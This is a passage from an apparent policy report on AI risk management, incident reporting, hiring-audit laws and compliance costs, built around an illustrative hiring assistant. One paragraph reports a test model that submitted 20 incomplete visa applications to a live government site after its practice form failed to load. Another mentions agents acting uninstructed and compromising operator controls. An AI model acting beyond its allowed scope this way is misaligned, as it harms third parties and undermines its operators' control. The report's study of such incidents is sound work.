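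The FDA's approach is difficult to copy for two reasons. It relies on an outside reviewer, whereas the hiring assistant's provider assesses its own system and would in effect approve its own plan. The provider could be tempted to write something as vague as "we will update the model from time to time". It also can't describe a model that its supplier hasn't built yet. It can specify in advance only the tests that the new model must pass, and GPT-4o's update shows how a harmful change can get through tests that don't look for it. Such a plan is therefore safer with a staged release and close monitoring after each change.

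### Reporting incidents

The serious incidents that providers must report under Article 73 include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. There are also outer limits, counted from when it becomes aware of the incident:

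- 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents.

One applicant who loses an interview because of a badly scanned CV is probably not a serious incident. Scores that systematically discriminate against women could well be one, and the provider would then have to report it within 15 days, or within 2 if the infringement is widespread. The provider's bias tests take six weeks, so it would have to report before it had the results. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report and requires only a "reasonable likelihood", not proof.

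The provider must then investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. But more applicants may lose an interview each day the faulty version stays in use. The sensible course is to save a copy of the system and its logs, inform the authority at once, and then repair the system.

The United States is still working out its approach. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces IR 8621, a report on a 14 May workshop with more than 400 participants. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. It identifies a need to update NIST's guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents, help model developers prepare, and improve how organisations collect evidence and share information. It also calls for clearer responsibilities among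 developers, deployers and users. The Future Society (2026) reached similar conclusions from the Athens Roundtable, a 2025 conference, including that organisations detect incidents too late and that their capacity to respond "exists on paper only".

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live US government website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The government processed none of the applications. The White House's AI task force then said that developers must disclose incidents involving their models immediately.

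Soon afterwards, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices that run from preparation to notifying the government and the public. It concentrates on agents that take significant actions without being instructed to and thereby compromise their operator's controls. The visa applications seem to fit this description, but a biased CV score does not. NIST's slides from the May workshop, *AI Incident Management*, describe planned guidance on misuse and malfunction that focuses on national security and public safety, so unfair hiring may get little attention there either. At the end of November, the task force was still considering how AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure should share incident information, according to THE Journal's *U.S. AI Task Force Tackles Vendor Incident Reporting*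 (2026).

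## Is there evidence that these processes reduce harm?

For AI, there is a fair amount of evidence on whether organisations carry out risk management processes, much less on whether their products change, and almost none on whether fewer people come to harm. These need separate evidence because a company can carry out a process without changing its product, and can change its product without preventing any harm. For the hiring assistant, a complete risk file would be evidence that the provider did the work, and the disabled "reject" button is evidence that the work changed the product. Showing that applicants are better off would require counting wrongful rejections before and after the change.

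### New York City's hiring law

The closest real-world test of these processes is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced since July 2023. The law covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement in hiring or promotion. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice.

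An independent auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Only 5% of the employers had published an audit, but the compliance rate can't be calculated from this figure because employers decide whether the law covers their use of the software. The law applies to an employer that gives the software's score more weight than any other factor, but not to one that uses it as a minor factor. Of the 26 employers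 that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation, and a low ratio could help a claimant win a much larger discrimination case. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This may be why only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8.

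*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examines the 116 audits the researchers could find up to November 2024. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This looks worse than the earlier result partly because a single low ratio puts an audit in that group. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. At least one audit used scores from a random number generator, which cannot be used to assess the software. The law requires a new audit every year, but the researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

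### How the city checked

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. DCWP had also found only one problem in its review of 32 companies' audits, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

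Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had published an audit. DCWP had therefore checked only employers that were already trying to comply. It told the state auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it was unlikely to see any if most complaints never reached it. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to look for violations without waiting for complaints.

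Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026, DCWP had a new commissioner, more staff and a research division, and was paying more attention to algorithmic decisions. The city has also ordered a study of hiring tools, but New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) limits it to the city's own employees.

Local Law 144 requires much less than Article 9 of the AI Act. The employer, rather than the company that built the software, must have two kinds of bias measured once a year. Nobody has to look for other hazards, consider misuse or fix a bad ratio. The law's poor results are therefore a warning about letting companies decide whether a law applies to them, but they are weak evidence about whether a full risk management process works. The AI Act reduces the problem of companies exempting themselves but does not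 remove it. The hiring assistant's provider cannot avoid the Act's requirements by claiming that recruiters give the score little weight, but it still classifies its own system.

### Did the tools or the outcomes change?

*Null Compliance* concluded that researchers cannot tell whether the law is reducing discrimination or increasing it. Gerchick and colleagues could not measure progress between 2023 and 2024 either, partly because audits often did not identify which version of a tool they covered.

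The law led some employers to avoid these tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). One employer in the 2023 survey had stopped using them for jobs in the city but kept them elsewhere. Applicants benefit from this only if recruiters are fairer than the software, and the law does not require anyone to compare the two.

Good overall results can also hide harm. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4 million applications that the company pymetrics had screened using online games. The company tried to remove bias from each model it built. Overall, it recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a comfortable ratio of 0.90. But of the 772 positions with enough data to examine separately, 10.6% showed adverse impact on Black applicants. According to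 *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), about 40,000 more applications would have advanced if the software had treated the affected groups like the most favoured one.

The data end in 2022, so they are not evidence about New York's Local Law 144. They also don't show that the company's efforts failed, since the disparities might have been larger without those efforts. But the law lets auditors pool different jobs, and an audit that pooled jobs here could have missed the disparities.

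*Applied and Filtered* (2026) found something similar at Barcelona's public employment agency. Hiring looked fair overall, with women making up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, but the impact ratio for full-time jobs was 0.76 at the shortlisting stage. The hiring assistant's provider would therefore need to compare groups within each type of vacancy and at each stage, as well as overall.

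### How AI developers score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published frameworks of 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would score 54%.

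| Part of the framework | Median score | Score if a company copied the best on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. The gap is widest for governance, where companies could copy arrangements from other industries.

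These grades apply to companies' written frameworks, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. The criteria build on an earlier proposal by one of the graders. Several companies have rewritten their frameworks since they were graded.

Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) examined whether 16 companies had kept the promises they made to the White House in 2023. They scored the companies on what they had disclosed, and the average was 52% overall but only 17% for protecting model weights from theft. Companies did best on measures such as watermarking, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). A low score may partly reflect secrecy, since companies have good reason not to publish details of their security.

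Neither study measures whether the commitments changed a model. OpenAI's decision to pause some of its work on Astra is one documented case in which a framework affected development, but a single case does not show how often this happens.

### Evidence from medicine and workplaces

Thomas Hwang and colleagues (2016) compared medical devices that reached the market first in Europe with those approved first in the United States, where regulators generally demanded stronger evidence. Safety alerts or recalls followed for 27% of the Europe-first devices and 14% of the US-first devices. Makers in both markets commonly followed ISO 14971, so if the rules caused the difference, the likely reason is the outside review of the evidence. The hiring assistant will not have that review. But companies may also have taken their riskier devices to Europe first.

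Studies of surgical checklists show how much can depend on the way a process is introduced. Alex Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals adopted a checklist with support from researchers. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government required hospitals to report whether they used a checklist. Hospitals reported very high use, but deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could be due to chance.

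The evidence for inspections is stronger. California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected, and David Levine and colleagues (2012) found that injuries fell by 9.4% at those workplaces compared with similar ones.

Hospitals count deaths and employers record injuries, but nobody routinely counts the suitable applicants who were denied an interview. Unlike a hip implant, a language model can also change several times a year. These studies are therefore better evidence about when rules work than about how much harm the AI Act will prevent.

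### What compliance costs

In the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification could add €3,000 to €7,500. The study behind the proposal estimated about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or 17% of the investment, according to DataGuidance. That estimate includes human oversight, which the Commission counted separately as a cost to users.

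The biggest dispute is over the quality management system that Article 17 requires. Commission staff left out its cost because most companies making AI systems already had one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). The research institute CEPS (2021), which worked on the Commission's study, estimated that a new one costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain.

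Mueller argued in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that a small or mid-sized firm could pay up to €400,000. That is roughly the highest set-up cost plus one year's maintenance. CEPS replied that only companies starting from nothing would pay the full amount. Few makers of medical scanners are probably in that position, but a start-up whose only product is a hiring assistant may well be.

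The German initiative appliedAI and its partners surveyed 113 European AI start-ups in 2022, before the EU AI Act was final. Half expected the Act to slow innovation, and 16% were considering giving up AI or moving outside the EU. Firms that feel threatened by a law may be more likely to answer such a survey, and those considering these steps may not take them.

In the illustrative example, risk controls cut wrongful rejections from 120 a year to ten. If the provider builds a quality management system from scratch and spreads the cost over five years, it pays about €110,000 to €137,000 a year, or €1,000 to €1,250 for each wrongful rejection avoided. Twice as many applications would roughly halve the cost per rejection avoided, so the same rule is less efficient for small companies. The calculation assumes that the provider would not have made any of the improvements without the process.

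### Is it mostly paperwork?

Critics can cite examples from New York. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not report how many applicants were in each group. Some researchers call this "audit washing", because a weak audit makes a company look more responsible than it is.

Defenders of these processes reply that records make failures traceable, and the same evidence supports this claim. Gerchick and colleagues could identify the audit based on random numbers because someone had published it. State auditors found potential problems in documents that the city had already reviewed. Bommasani and colleagues could examine each position because pymetrics had stored every score and gave them access, under an agreement that did not let the company edit or veto their research.

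Each of these discoveries depended on an outsider who had access and chose to investigate. Some New York employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier record. Tracing a failure afterwards also does not restore the interview an applicant lost. Paperwork is therefore most likely to be meaningless when a company chooses the scope, the data and the auditor, and nobody else checks.

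Defenders also point out that the AI Act's main duties do not yet apply to hiring systems. This is a good answer to the claim that the Act has failed, but it isn't evidence that it will succeed.

### A study that could settle the matter

Comparing products released before and after the AI Act's deadline would be misleading, because more careful companies may choose different release dates from less careful ones. Random assignment avoids this problem. An authority could offer 100 providers of hiring software expert help with the full risk management process, and draw lots to decide which 50 receive it in early 2027 and which 50 wait until the autumn. All of them could still meet the December deadline.

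During the summer, the authority would compare the two groups. Inspectors would check whether the risk files were complete, engineers would list what had changed in each product, and experienced recruiters would grade a random sample of applications without knowing which group each product belonged to. If the early group had better files but just as many wrongful rejections, the critics would be right about these products.

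The authority should choose and pay the recruiters itself. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned pollution auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, instead of letting the factories choose and pay them. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

Suppose the study should be able to detect a fall in wrongful rejections from six per 1,000 applications to three. With the same significance level and power as in the monitoring example, each group needs about 7,800 graded applications. But applications to the same product share its faults, so each one adds less information. If recruiters grade $m$ applications per product, and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes within a product, the number needed rises by a factor of

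$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With an illustrative $\rho$ of 0.002 and 226 applications per product, the factor is 1.45, so the study needs about 11,300 applications in each group, or 22,600 altogether. Two recruiters each spending three minutes on every application would take 2,260 hours in total, little more than a year's work for one person.

Providers that volunteer may be more careful than the rest, so the effect could differ among reluctant ones. After the deadline, the authority could test this by randomly choosing which providers to inspect first, as California did with workplaces. Neither design would work for the catastrophic risks in the Code of Practice, because there might be no catastrophes to count, even among 100 companies over many years. For those risks, researchers can test only intermediate outcomes, such as whether safeguards withstand a skilled attacker.
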